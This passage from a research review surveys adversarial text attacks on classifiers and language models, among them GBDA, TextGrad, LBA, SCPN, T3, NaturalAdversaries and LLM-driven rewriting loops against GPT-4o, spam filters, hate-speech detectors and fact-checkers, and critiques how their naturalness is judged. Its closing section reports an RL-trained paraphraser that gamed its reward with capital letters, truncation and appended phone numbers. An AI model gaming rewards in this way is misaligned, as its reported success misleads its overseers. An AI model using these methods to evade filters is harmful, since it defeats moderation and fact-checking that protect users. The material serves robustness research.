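| Dataset | No attack (%) | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
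| AG News | 95.1 | 2.5 (0.82) | 8.8 (0.69) | 10.6 (0.63) | 13.0 (0.75) |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 4.7 (0.92) | 2.6 (0.83) | 5.1 (0.77) | 12.0 (0.90) |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 3.0 (0.92) | 8.5 (0.92) | 11.4 (0.86) | 24.0 (0.95) |

The transfer attack needed between a sixth and a half as many queries to BERT as BERT-Attack did, not counting the work on GPT-2. BAE preserved more similarity but fooled the classifier less often.

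Guo and colleagues also ran the attack without the fluency term. In a news story about Turkey's talks to join the European Union, this produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the term, the attack produced a "eurozone Union" holding "accession talks with Barcelona". The second version is grammatical and uses real words, but many readers would still notice that Barcelona is not a country.

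The similarity term did not reliably preserve the correct label either. In a story about the computer market, GBDA changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers" and "Market" to "Index", and the victim reclassified the story from science to business, which may well be the right label after the edits. In a sentence pair about pesticides, it changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The result is ungrammatical and nearly reverses the meaning, so a different answer from the victim was justified.

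GBDA may produce some odd combinations because it draws the token at each position independently. If "San" and "Los" were equally likely at one position and "Francisco" and "Angeles" at the next, half the draws would pair them wrongly. The fluency penalty can prevent this only by pushing each position towards a single choice. GBDA also cannot insert or delete tokens, which Guo and colleagues say may make its texts less natural.

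### What the weights buy

Two later comparisons suggest that GBDA's fluency penalty gave it no clear advantage. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that GBDA succeeded on 85.7% of short film-review texts, with an average perplexity of 314. BAE, which has no fluency term in its objective, succeeded on 86.6% with a perplexity of 287. The paper's own gradient attack, also called TextGrad, succeeded on 93.5% with a perplexity of 266 and took about a third of GBDA's time.

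TextGrad takes its candidates from a masked language model and adds a perplexity penalty. Hou and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual attack loss, works poorly with such a penalty because it keeps rewarding more confident errors after the label has changed. They use a loss that drops to zero once the label changes, so any further optimisation targets fluency. GBDA's loss also drops to zero, but only after the wrong label leads by a margin of 3 to 10, so the attack keeps optimising for misclassification for longer.

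*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares GBDA and TextGrad on five tasks. On four of them, the attack with the higher success rate also had the higher perplexity. On news classification, GBDA succeeded on only 46.7% of texts, at a perplexity of 193, while TextGrad succeeded on 85.9%, at 298. On a sentence-pair task, GBDA had both the higher success rate (97.5% against 93.7%) and the higher perplexity (715 against 360). Guo and colleagues' own figures imply a success rate of about 97% for GBDA on news, so the result probably depends heavily on the chosen weights. The 2024 paper also warns against judging attacks by perplexity, a warning discussed in a later section.

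*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021), short for "rewrite and rollback", replaces three neighbouring words at a time. Under an acceptance rule like MHA's, it accepts any rewrite that raises its score and accepts a worse one with a probability that shrinks as the score falls. The score combines three penalties, which apply when perplexity exceeds the original's, when sentence similarity falls below 0.95, and while the victim model still ranks the right label first. Every ten steps, R&R undoes edits that are not needed for the misclassification.

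The published weights allow a large rise in perplexity when it helps the attack. Raising a two-label victim's confidence in the wrong label from 2% to 50% offsets a rise in perplexity to just over two and a half times the original's. The similarity penalty and the rollback step further restrict the edits, and the evaluation counted only texts with a similarity of at least 0.95.

Raters gave R&R's texts higher fluency scores than TextFooler's on all five datasets, by 0.12 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Agreement with the original label ranged from 76% on hateful tweets to 99% on news. The raters did not score the original texts, so the results don't show how close R&R's texts came to human writing.

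A perplexity-based defence that removes conspicuous words from a sentence cut R&R's success rate on news from 54.1% to 22.3%, so many of its successes seem to have relied on such words. R&R's search did penalise perplexity, but only as an average over the whole text, whereas the defence checks individual words.

### A penalty, a limit or a sample

Guo and colleagues contrast their penalties with the usual hard constraint. If $\ell$ is the attack loss and $\rho$ measures the departure from natural or faithful text, the two approaches are

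$$\min_{x'} \ell(x') \ \text{ subject to } \rho(x') \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{x'} \ell(x') + \lambda\rho(x')$$

A hard limit at least guarantees that the score stays within a set bound. A limit that allowed a tenfold fall in probability would have rejected the sentence in the worked example. But the search gains nothing by staying well inside the limit, so its results tend to land close to it, and it finds nothing when no successful text meets the limit. The search also exploits errors in the score, as attacks on similarity filters do.

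A soft penalty lowers a rewrite's score for any departure from natural text, so the more natural of two equally successful rewrites scores higher. However, a large enough gain against the victim can outweigh any penalty. The same penalty weight can also be too strict for one text and too loose for another, because victims are more confident about some texts and some originals are harder for the language model to predict.

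Sampling avoids fixing on one extreme text, but its results depend on how many bad texts there are. Suppose that for every natural rewrite that fools the victim there are 1,000 odd ones, each one-hundredth as probable as the natural one under the target distribution. Together the odd ones are ten times as probable as the natural one, so a perfect sampler produces an odd text 91% of the time. A search for the most probable successful text would choose a natural one.

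Real samplers may also fail to reach their target. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, explain that simple random changes to text are almost never accepted, because there are so many possible word sequences. Gradients can suggest better changes, but using them requires treating words as points in a continuous space. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out that one such approach is biased and proposes a more principled one. Du and colleagues then showed that this method also generally misses its target, because it assumes that every word occupies an equal share of the space. Their own corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text, so when output is odd, it is worth checking whether the sampler has converged before blaming the language model.

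### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly keep these designs. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies GBDA's relaxation and two penalties to questions about images. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) balances misclassification against naturalness and accounts for context beyond the sentence.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling to victims that return only a label. It swaps in random synonyms until the label changes, then keeps revising the altered words to improve the text, querying the victim only about revisions that pass the acceptance test. Its target multiplies an estimate of how much each position matters by a quality score, in which changing fewer words counts for 50%, similarity for 25%, grammar for 15% and perplexity for 10%. Because the score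 adds these parts, a very improbable sentence can still score well if it does well on the others. As printed, the perplexity term rises with perplexity, presumably by mistake.

With 50 queries per text, LBA fooled a BERT classifier on 90.7% of one-sentence film reviews. It changed 14% of the words, compared with at least 21% for other label-only attacks from the same starting point. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 71.7% of these reviews and, with 200 queries, on 50.7% of Yelp reviews, but it changed about a fifth of the words.

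The texts were often hard to read. GPT-4o rated only 38% of the one-sentence reviews and 16% of the news items that fooled BERT as fully understandable, compared with 68% of the longer IMDB reviews. In a separate test with a larger query budget, ten volunteers chose the original label for 70.4% of the one-sentence reviews and 90.6% of the IMDB reviews.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for three-word phrases that change a classifier's label when placed before any review, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which an earlier method had produced. They restricted the phrases to common grammatical patterns and subtracted 0.00005 times GPT-2's perplexity from the attack score. At that weight, cutting perplexity from 5,000 to 1,000 raises the score by only 0.2, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5.

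The new phrases cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. One phrase, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is good English but also expresses a negative opinion. A person reading it at the start of a glowing review might reasonably call the result negative, or at least mixed. The perplexity score also covered only the phrase, so it didn't measure how awkwardly the phrase joins the review.

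*Q-FAKER* applies the language model one word at a time. The attack keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write the rest, while the gradient of a substitute classifier steers GPT-2 towards the wrong label. It never queries the victim. To preserve fluency, it combines the steered probabilities $\tilde{p}$ with the original ones:

$$p_{\text{fusion}} \propto p_{\text{orig}}^{\,0.03} \cdot \tilde{p}^{\,0.97}$$

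With these exponents, the original model has little influence. If two words are equally likely under the steered model but one was 5,000 times less likely under the original GPT-2, that word loses less than a quarter of its weight relative to the other. Any fluency must therefore come mainly from keeping the steering gentle.

The output was still fluent, with an average perplexity of 26 on fake product reviews, compared with 1,281 for BERT-Attack. In a small study, four people rated the altered texts slightly more natural than the originals, at 4.11 against 3.93 out of 5 on one dataset and 3.87 against 3.64 on another. The originals were informal online writing, so the raters may have preferred tidier prose. With one attempt per text, the attack succeeded on about half of the texts in two tests of sensitive-information detectors, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two tests of spam filters.

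## Generating whole sentences with trained generators

An attack can have a trained generator write a new sentence instead of editing an existing text. One model that has learned from human writing then produces every word, so there are no substituted words that might clash with the rest of the sentence. Most of these attacks date from 2017 to 2022 and use generators that are small by current standards.

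### Searching the codes around a sentence

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched among codes instead of words. A code is a list of numbers that a decoder can turn into a sentence. Their system for text has three trained parts.

- An autoencoder compresses a sentence into 300 numbers and reconstructs the sentence from them.
- A generator turns 100 random numbers into a sentence code. It learns by competing with a critic, a second network that tries to tell its codes from those of real sentences. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
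- An inverter does the generator's job backwards, estimating which 100 numbers would have produced a given sentence.

If $G$ stands for the generator and decoder together, $I$ for the inverter and $f$ for the victim model, the attack looks for

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

In words, it wants the sentence with the nearest code that changes the victim's prediction. The simpler of two search methods works as follows.

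1. The inverter computes the code of the original sentence.
2. The attack draws 100 random codes within a distance of 0.01, decodes each one and queries the victim with the results.
3. If no prediction changes, it draws 100 more codes at a distance of 0.01 to 0.02, and so on outwards.
4. Once some sentences succeed, it returns the one whose code is nearest to the original's.

The attack needs only the victim's labels. It doesn't reward fooling the victim by a wide margin, which removes one incentive to produce strange text. But the objective compares only the victim's two predictions, so it doesn't ensure that the correct label stays the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small enough change in the code will preserve it.

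They trained the system on SNLI sentences of up to ten words and attacked three classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the classifiers judge whether "The man is walking his dog" follows from a statement that a man in shorts is grilling. The weakest classifier changed its answer when the sentence became "The man is walking by the dog." To fool the strongest, the attack needed "A man is winning a race", which has little to do with the original sentence.

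This pattern held across 1,260 test sentences. In a pilot study, people also judged the attacks on two of the classifiers, using 20 sentence pairs with four responses per question.

| Victim model | Accuracy (%) | Average distance to the adversarial code | Judged grammatical (%) | Judged similar to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 62.0 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
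| LSTM | 69.6 | 0.14 | 86 | 81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0 | 0.26 | 78 | 58 |

Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to compare the robustness of classifiers without labelled data. The same result means that an attacker must search further from the original sentence to fool a better classifier, which takes more queries. The simple search needs about 2,600 queries to reach a distance of 0.26. A second method, which starts with a wide search and then narrows it, is about four times faster.

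Small distances did not guarantee small changes in meaning. A vector of 100 standard normal numbers typically has a length of about 10, so even 0.26 is a tiny step, yet in nearly half the responses, participants did not judge the TreeLSTM sentences similar to the originals. In one case, the statement was that a man walks among large trees, and the attack changed "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". The TreeLSTM's prediction changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is arguably correct for the new sentence. The pilot study did not ask participants for labels, so it can't show how often the new prediction was correct.

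Their test on Google Translate handled this problem better. It looked for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. For "People sitting in a living room eating", the translation fused "living room" and "eating" into one noun. A program can check for this failure without knowing the original sentence, and drift in meaning does no harm when a tester can define an error this way.

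### Controlling what changes

Later attacks controlled more closely how the new sentence could differ from the old one. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) controlled sentence structure in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They started from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, made by translating the Czech side of a Czech-English parallel corpus into English. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence, and their network, SCPN, learned to rewrite one sentence of a pair using the structure of the other.

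An attacker gives SCPN a rough template, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full grammatical tree, and another writes the sentence. With this template, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

The attack used ten common templates to paraphrase each sentence, without using the victim model's responses to guide the rewriting. At least one paraphrase changed a correct prediction for 41.8% of film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% when ten ordinary back-translations were used instead. On a sentence-pair task, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%.

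Three workers rated each of 100 SCPN paraphrases. About 62% of the ratings were "grammatical paraphrase", 19% "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 18% "not a paraphrase". A filter had already removed outputs with too little word overlap or similarity, so SCPN still relied partly on filtering. In a separate test of 100 adversarial texts per task, again with three workers per text, 77% of the film-review sentences and 78% of the sentence pairs kept their original label. Neither test measured whether the text seemed to be written by a person.

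Some failures came from templates that didn't suit the sentence. For example, a line about Captain Picard preparing the Borg became "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything". Other paraphrases lost part of the content, such as one that dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from a film review.

*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacks a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews by changing the product category, which should have no bearing on the label. An encoder and decoder first learned to copy reviews, and the decoder then learned to produce text that a second classifier would assign to a chosen category. For each review, the attack generates a version for each of the other nine categories and keeps the one that most increases the sentiment classifier's loss. In one example, a positive review of an "amazing knife" became a review of an "amazing case" used for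 an iPhone, and the sentiment classifier classified it as negative.

Having so few candidates is a useful safeguard, because the selected review can be unnatural at most nine times as often as an average rewrite, however strong the victim is. This limit doesn't help much if rewrites are often unnatural, and Wang and colleagues did no human evaluation of CAT-Gen. CAT-Gen's output had lower perplexity than TextFooler's under two of three language models and slightly higher perplexity under the third (359 against 337).

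Changing the category can also change the label. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a toaster. In the knife example, the customer in the original review "only switched" after tiring of the old knife, while the new review mentions an "only problem", which is more negative.

CAT-Gen's transfer results have the same problem. The attacks still fooled a retrained copy of the victim 51% of the time, compared with 15% for TextFooler's, and the paper treats this as a sign that they are more meaningful. But a review whose sentiment has really changed would also "fool" every good classifier, so people need to label the attacked reviews before the higher rate can count as a strength.

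### Adding a generated sentence or phrase

Another way to preserve the original meaning is to leave the text intact and add to it. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) adds one sentence. It encodes a starting sentence along its grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, and uses the victim's gradients to find a small change in the code. A decoder then generates a new sentence with the same tree. One version changes a single code for the whole sentence, and another changes the codes of individual words.

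On Yelp reviews, the sentence version cut BERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 36.3%, and the word version cut it to 0.7%. Twenty-eight workers compared 600 pairs of outputs, with at least five votes per pair. They preferred the sentence version in 66% of the sentiment pairs and 70% of the question-answering pairs. Nobody compared either version with human writing.

The sentence version could still produce very odd text, even with a fixed grammatical tree. To make a question-answering model answer "Donald Trump", it added "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985" to a passage about television. It also added a sentence containing "chickens and chickens walking around" to a Yelp review that mentioned "donkeys and chickens walking around". A reader would probably notice the near repetition even if the added sentence were fluent.

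T3 was also meant not to mislead people. In a test with 505 workers and 100 pairs of original and altered texts per task, the workers' accuracy on sentiment fell from 95% on the original texts to 82% on the altered ones, and their score for answering questions fell from 91.0 to about 82. The paper describes human performance as barely affected, which understates the drop for sentiment. On questions, part of the fall came from breaking tied votes at random. Resolving ties in favour of the answer closest to the truth raised one adversarial score from 82.9 to 89.2.

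Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for phrases that would fool a classifier when placed in front of any input. They used the same kind of autoencoder as Zhao and colleagues, trained on a billion words of text. The attack starts with 256 random noise vectors and uses the victim's gradient to adjust each one for 1,000 steps, keeping it within a fixed distance of its starting point. For each resulting phrase, it adds the victim's accuracy to 0.05 times the phrase's GPT-2 loss, then uses the phrase with the lowest total.

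Adding the phrase "combined energy efficiency" to negative film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 82.6% to 20.0%. The best of 256 random three-word outputs from the generator, chosen without gradient search, cut it only to 66.8%. The full attack found an eight-word phrase that cut accuracy to 8.6%, but the phrase was ungrammatical ("will deliver a deeply affected children from parents").

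Workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, gave five judgements on each of 675 texts, split equally between this attack, an earlier trigger attack and real text. They called 44% of the new attack's texts natural, compared with 23% for the earlier attack and 83% for real text. They also compared 450 pairs of triggers and preferred the new one 78% of the time. This fell to 61% when the triggers appeared in front of real text, so a phrase that reads well alone may not fit where the attacker puts it.

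Some of the triggers also changed the correct answer. On SNLI, adding "a man stabbed his son" before the sentence to be judged cut accuracy on "entailment" pairs to 0.03%. But if the statement mentions no stabbing, the lengthened sentence no longer follows from it, so the classifier should change its answer. For sentiment, Song and colleagues had at least banned a list of sentiment words from the triggers.

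*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a robustness benchmark, later included both SCPN and T3 among *Adversarial GLUE*'s sentence-level attacks.

### New texts built around the victim's cues

*NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) discards the original sentence. It finds words that the victim relies on and uses a generator to write a new text that contains those words but should get a different label. For example, if a classifier treats "women" and "hate" as signs of hate speech, a harmless sentence containing both words might fool it.

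The attack has two stages.

1. **Finding the cues.** An explanation method scores how much each word contributed to the victim's decision, and the attack keeps the top 20%. The black-box version uses LIME, which hides random words in 2,000 copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the victim's responses. The white-box version uses integrated gradients, which add up the victim's gradients as the input changes gradually from blank to the full text.
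2. **Writing the text.** A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters learns from examples that the victim classified correctly. Each example lists the influential words $z$ and the label $y$, followed by the text $S$. The model thereby learns to approximate $P(S \mid z, y)$. To attack, it receives the same words with a different label $y'$ and writes a text from $P(S \mid z, y')$.

The attacks targeted a RoBERTa model that detects hate speech and a DeBERTa model that classifies sentence pairs. For the second task, the generator wrote only the second sentence of each pair. Gabriel and colleagues took 150 examples from each method and had three workers judge each one, drawing on 156 workers for hate speech and 79 for sentence pairs. They used the workers' labels to determine whether the classifier had made an error. They also tested whether the same texts worked on a BERT-based classifier that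 the attack had not targeted.

| Task | Attack | Judged natural (%) | Success on the victim (%) | Success on a second classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 53 | 69 | 59 |
| Hate speech | HotFlip | 27 | 30 | 55 |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67 | 30 | 55 |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 73 | 21 | 36 |
| Sentence pairs | TextFooler | 57 | 57 | 46 |
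| Sentence pairs | HotFlip | 64 | 33 | 38 |
| Sentence pairs | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73 | 31 | 43 |
| Sentence pairs | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 89 | 27 | 42 |

The gradient version produced the most natural text on both tasks and had the lowest success rate against both victim models. With 150 examples per method, chance is unlikely to explain its differences from TextFooler, but it could explain the differences between its success rates and those of the LIME version.

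### Does naturalness cost success?

The table doesn't show that an attacker has to give up success to gain naturalness. On hate speech, HotFlip was less natural than the LIME version and no more successful. On the second classifiers, the LIME version came within three or four points of TextFooler's success rate, and readers found its texts natural 14 to 16 points more often. TextFooler had a large lead only on the victim it searched against.

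That search probably explains much of the difference. TextFooler keeps querying the victim until the label changes, whereas NaturalAdversaries, as described, writes its text without checking whether it fools the victim. If each text had an independent 21% chance of success, writing ten and keeping any that worked would give at least one success about 91% of the time. However, keeping only the successes could raise the share of unnatural text.

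Gabriel and colleagues show that some successful texts received high naturalness scores, but the table doesn't give the share that were both natural and successful. The separate rates do put limits on that share. On hate speech, 53% of TextFooler's texts were natural and 69% succeeded, so at least 22% were both. For the gradient version, the share was at most 21%. A tester willing to discard unnatural texts by hand might therefore have got more usable examples per attempt from TextFooler. On sentence pairs, the share was between 14% and 57% for TextFooler and between 16% and 27% for the gradient version, so either could have had the higher share.

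Song and colleagues offer more direct evidence against a fixed trade-off between attack strength and naturalness. Among 256 candidate triggers for one task, the correlation between the victim's accuracy and GPT-2 loss was only −0.08, and some triggers did well on both. Without the GPT-2 term in the ranking, perplexity was seven to nine times higher, while the victim's accuracy was only slightly lower. The triggers were short phrases, and a language model rather than people scored their naturalness, but the results suggest that an attacker with many candidates can often improve naturalness with little loss of attack strength.

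The success rates are uncertain because a new text has no original to take a label from. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) notes that generated text is hard to label correctly when it is adversarial by design. The generator may also produce text that doesn't match the label it was given, so an attacker can't assume that a text requested as harmless is harmless.

Human labels solve this only if the labelling rule is sound. In the hate-speech test, a text counted as toxic if any of three workers labelled it toxic. If each worker wrongly labelled harmless texts toxic 15% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would mislabel 39% of harmless texts, while a majority vote would mislabel 6%. A classifier that correctly labelled those texts harmless would appear to have made errors.

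One of the published successes illustrates the risk. The text is positive about a vaccine's popularity but expresses doubt about whether it "would be a good thing for our democracy". Its official label is toxic, although many readers would see nothing hateful in it. The workers were told to define harm broadly, which may not match what the classifier had learned to detect. The same definition applied to every attack, so it casts more doubt on the success rates than on the ranking of the attacks.

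The workers did not rate ordinary human texts, so the study's naturalness scores have no baseline. They answered a single question about whether the text was coherent, well formed and likely written by a person. For sentence pairs, that question covered both sentences, although a person had written one of them. The results also don't show how often the classifiers err on fresh, unaltered texts of the same kind. If the hate-speech model gets 21% of those wrong, the attack has only found the model's ordinary mistakes.

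### Old generators or a flawed design?

The output in these studies is garbled mostly because the generators of the time were weak. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the earlier systems were smaller still. They also reconstructed text poorly. T3's tree autoencoder had an average reconstruction loss of 0.63, compared with 1.43 for a standard one. If these are averages per word, the tree decoder typically gave the correct word a probability of about 53%, and the standard decoder about 24%. A poor reconstruction changes the text before the attack's search for weaknesses begins.

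The researchers probably kept to short texts because a review of several hundred words contains far more detail than one short code can easily preserve. Zhao and colleagues used texts of at most ten words, CAT-Gen used texts of at most 25, and T3 generated only one sentence of a longer passage.

In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) returned to searching among codes, using a better autoencoder, OPTIMUS, built from BERT and GPT-2. Their attack uses the victim's confidence scores to adjust the mean of a distribution of codes, and penalises low similarity to the original. The table compares the success of this attack and Zhao and colleagues' attack against a BERT classifier, with sentence similarity in brackets.

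| Dataset | OPTIMUS attack | GAN attack |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (short texts) | 81.2% (0.72) | 70.2% (0.62) |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 62.2% (0.65) | 44.6% (0.51) |
| Yelp (long reviews) | 66.9% (0.71) | 38.6% (0.48) |

The newer attack did better in every test, and its lead was larger on long reviews, although both attacks were less successful on long reviews than on short news items. The improvement can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone, because the new attack also used confidence scores and a similarity penalty that the old one lacked.

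Diffusion models, which produce output by gradually removing noise, are another possible replacement. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces their use against text classifiers to an early attack by Qiu and colleagues but finds no modern follow-up that uses a diffusion model designed for discrete text.

Drift in meaning is mainly a design problem. A better generator would make "The man is lost in a bed" more fluent, but the sentence would still describe a different situation, and the search would still accept it. A similarity penalty helps, but it reintroduces the errors of similarity scores.

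*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger generator, the billion-parameter autoencoder SONAR, to attack models that mark the part of an image described in a query. Reinforcement learning moves the query's encoding towards paraphrases that produce worse markings, while a penalty keeps the encoding near the original. The attack succeeded up to twice as often as earlier methods, but only after the researchers had filtered the outputs for valid paraphrases.

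They checked 310 pairs of original and adversarial queries by hand to test that filter. The published precision and recall figures imply that 111 pairs, or 36%, were valid. The sample mixed SPARTA's output with that of competing attacks, so the valid share of SPARTA's own pairs could be higher or lower. The best automatic detector combined a language model with checks on similarity, capital letters and punctuation, but about a third of the pairs it accepted were invalid.

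## Rewriting with large language models

The generators described so far often failed to write good sentences. A large language model can rewrite a whole review in good English, so an attacker can now get fluent text with little effort. The attacker still has to find a rewrite that the victim model misclassifies but whose correct label hasn't changed. The rewrite may also have to sound like a particular person, which a language model's default prose rarely does.

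### Asking a model for single words

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes only one part of the usual word-swap design. Its attack, LLM-Attack, ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, then prompts the language model ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms that fit the word's sentence. It keeps the usual filters and adds a rule against changing names and pronouns, so it is not natural by construction.

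The researchers also ran TextFooler and BAE with the same filters, and two evaluators judged successful texts from all three attacks.

| Attack | Success, short film reviews (%) | Success, IMDB (%) | Success, Yelp (%) | Suspected (%) | Correctly labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original filters | 89.8 | 98.7 | 94.9 | not tested | not tested |
| TextFooler, shared filters | 31.4 | 76.0 | 66.2 | 56.5 | 78.3 |
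| BAE, shared filters | 16.2 | 36.4 | 21.4 | 39.1 | 77.2 |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5 | 53.7 | 42.3 | 13.0 | 89.1 |

The last three rows use the same filters, so the difference in suspicion probably comes from the candidates. The earlier calculation about filters predicts this, since the same filter's output contains a higher proportion of natural text when its input does.

The test was small, with percentages consistent with 46 texts per attack, each judged by both evaluators. The evaluators correctly labelled 90.2% of the originals, so LLM-Attack's texts were about as easy to label as the originals. However, the paper gives no suspicion rate for the originals, so it's unclear how close 13% is to the rate for ordinary writing.

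### Rewriting in rounds

A language model can also rewrite the whole text and try again if the attack fails. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two such attacks. Each round of the more elaborate one, Dynamic Deceptor, has four steps.

1. One language model explains why the victim gave its answer.
2. A second turns the explanation into instructions for this particular text.
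3. A third rewrites the text.
4. A fourth scores how much of the meaning survived.

The attack runs for up to eight rounds, using the outcome of each to revise the instructions for the next. Static Deceptor leaves out the first two steps and only tells the rewriting model whether its rewrite fooled the victim and stayed close enough to the original.

With GPT-4o as both attacker and victim, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 96.8% of hateful posts, 75.0% of toxic comments, 65.5% of false political statements and about half of the messages in two spam collections. Static Deceptor's success rates were within five percentage points of these on every dataset except text-message spam, where it succeeded on 25.3% of messages, compared with 51.5% for Dynamic Deceptor. Static Deceptor cost 1.5 cents per text, and Dynamic Deceptor cost 7 cents. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed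 at least 94% of the successful rewrites.

The success rates are harder to trust, because the researchers did not have people relabel the rewrites. They inspected some by hand and found that hateful and toxic posts had become less aggressive, so a classifier that labels such a post harmless may well be right. Some fake news had gained a fictional setting, yet the similarity checker still gave it a high score. When Llama 3 was the attacker, many of Static Deceptor's texts kept only fragments of the original message.

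Two further results would be expected if the rewritten posts were no longer hateful. The posts always fooled a different classifier, and paraphrasing them before classification restored the original label in only 2.2% of cases. Sultana and colleagues attribute the second result to paraphrasing itself, which they note tends to remove hateful language.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems, which search for evidence and then judge a claim true or false. The attacker saw only the verdict and had ten queries per claim. One GPT-4o agent rewrote the claim, and another revised the first agent's instructions after each failure. Every rewrite had to pass two similarity scores, a check by GPT-4o that the core claim was unchanged, and a coherence check by a smaller model.

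The table shows the success rates on a sample of 500 political claims. The last column gives the rate when GPT-4o simplified each rewritten claim before the system checked it.

| Fact-checking system | Fixed instructions (%) | Revised instructions (%) | Revised instructions, text simplified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar model | 14.6 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| ICL | 20.1 | 30.4 | 10.6 |
| Verifact | 35.9 | 40.3 | 20.8 |
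| ClaimBuster | 95.0 | 97.0 | 58.3 |

ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. The researchers counted its "not enough info" responses as errors, so almost any rewording could count as a successful attack.

The version with fixed instructions is close to the two-step attack described earlier, which samples again after each failure. On the three newer systems, revising the instructions added only 4 to 10 percentage points to the success rate. Most of the success therefore came from having ten rewrites to choose from.

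The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals. Their average perplexity was between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the originals, so by that measure they were more natural. But they were also harder to read. The Flesch reading-ease score fell from 64 to between 40 and 43, or from roughly eighth-grade to college level, which is odd for a remark that a politician made at a rally.

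The rewrites also used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which can change the correct verdict. "The senator reportedly voted for the bill" can be true even if no such vote took place. Simplifying the text cut the attack's success on the newer systems by 48% to 65%. This suggests that much of the success came from the elaborate style, although simplification may also have removed hedges that had changed the claim. Three annotators helped set the similarity thresholds using 200 other pairs of claims, but Bethany and colleagues leave human evaluation of the attack's own output to future work.

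Researchers use similar loops to look for weaknesses in the safeguards of chat models.

### Training a rewriter against the victim

Prompting leaves the rewriting model itself unchanged. An attacker can instead train it on the victim's responses, as Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did. They started with a T5 language model that paraphrases sentences, and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. For an original $x$ and a rewrite $x'$, the reward is

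$$R(x, x') = r(x, x') - b(x) - \beta D_{KL}$$

The first term, $r$, grows as the victim model's confidence in the correct label falls. It is zero if the rewrite fails any of five tests, which cover contradiction, similarity, linguistic acceptability, length and added phrases such as "however". The second term, $b(x)$, is the average reward for rewrites of the same original, and subtracting it makes training more stable. The third term is the penalty, discussed earlier, for moving away from the original paraphraser.

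For each test sentence, the trained model wrote 48 paraphrases, and the attack succeeded if at least one of them passed the tests and fooled the victim. With the best search settings, training raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the best of three training runs. Elsewhere the paper gives 61.9% and 82.0%, which may be averages, since results varied widely between runs.

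In a small human check on the financial news, all the successful texts from the untrained paraphraser kept their original label, but only 59% of those from the trained model did. The figure for the strongest word-level attack was 50%. If we take one successful text per sentence, 100 sentences would yield about 52 valid adversarial texts from the trained model and 11 from the untrained one. Training was therefore worthwhile, but someone would have to find and remove the trained model's 36 or so invalid texts.

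In one borderline published example, net sales that "decreased" to EUR 49.8 million in the original "were limited to" that amount in the rewrite. The victim's label changed from negative to neutral, but a reader might also find the new wording milder. Some versions also change the previous year's figure from 59.9 million to 59.

During training, the model found many ways to earn reward without paraphrasing. It scattered capital letters, cut sentences short, repeated "and" up to the length limit, switched briefly into French and appended phone numbers. The researchers added the tests for length and for phrases like "however" after the model exploited their absence.

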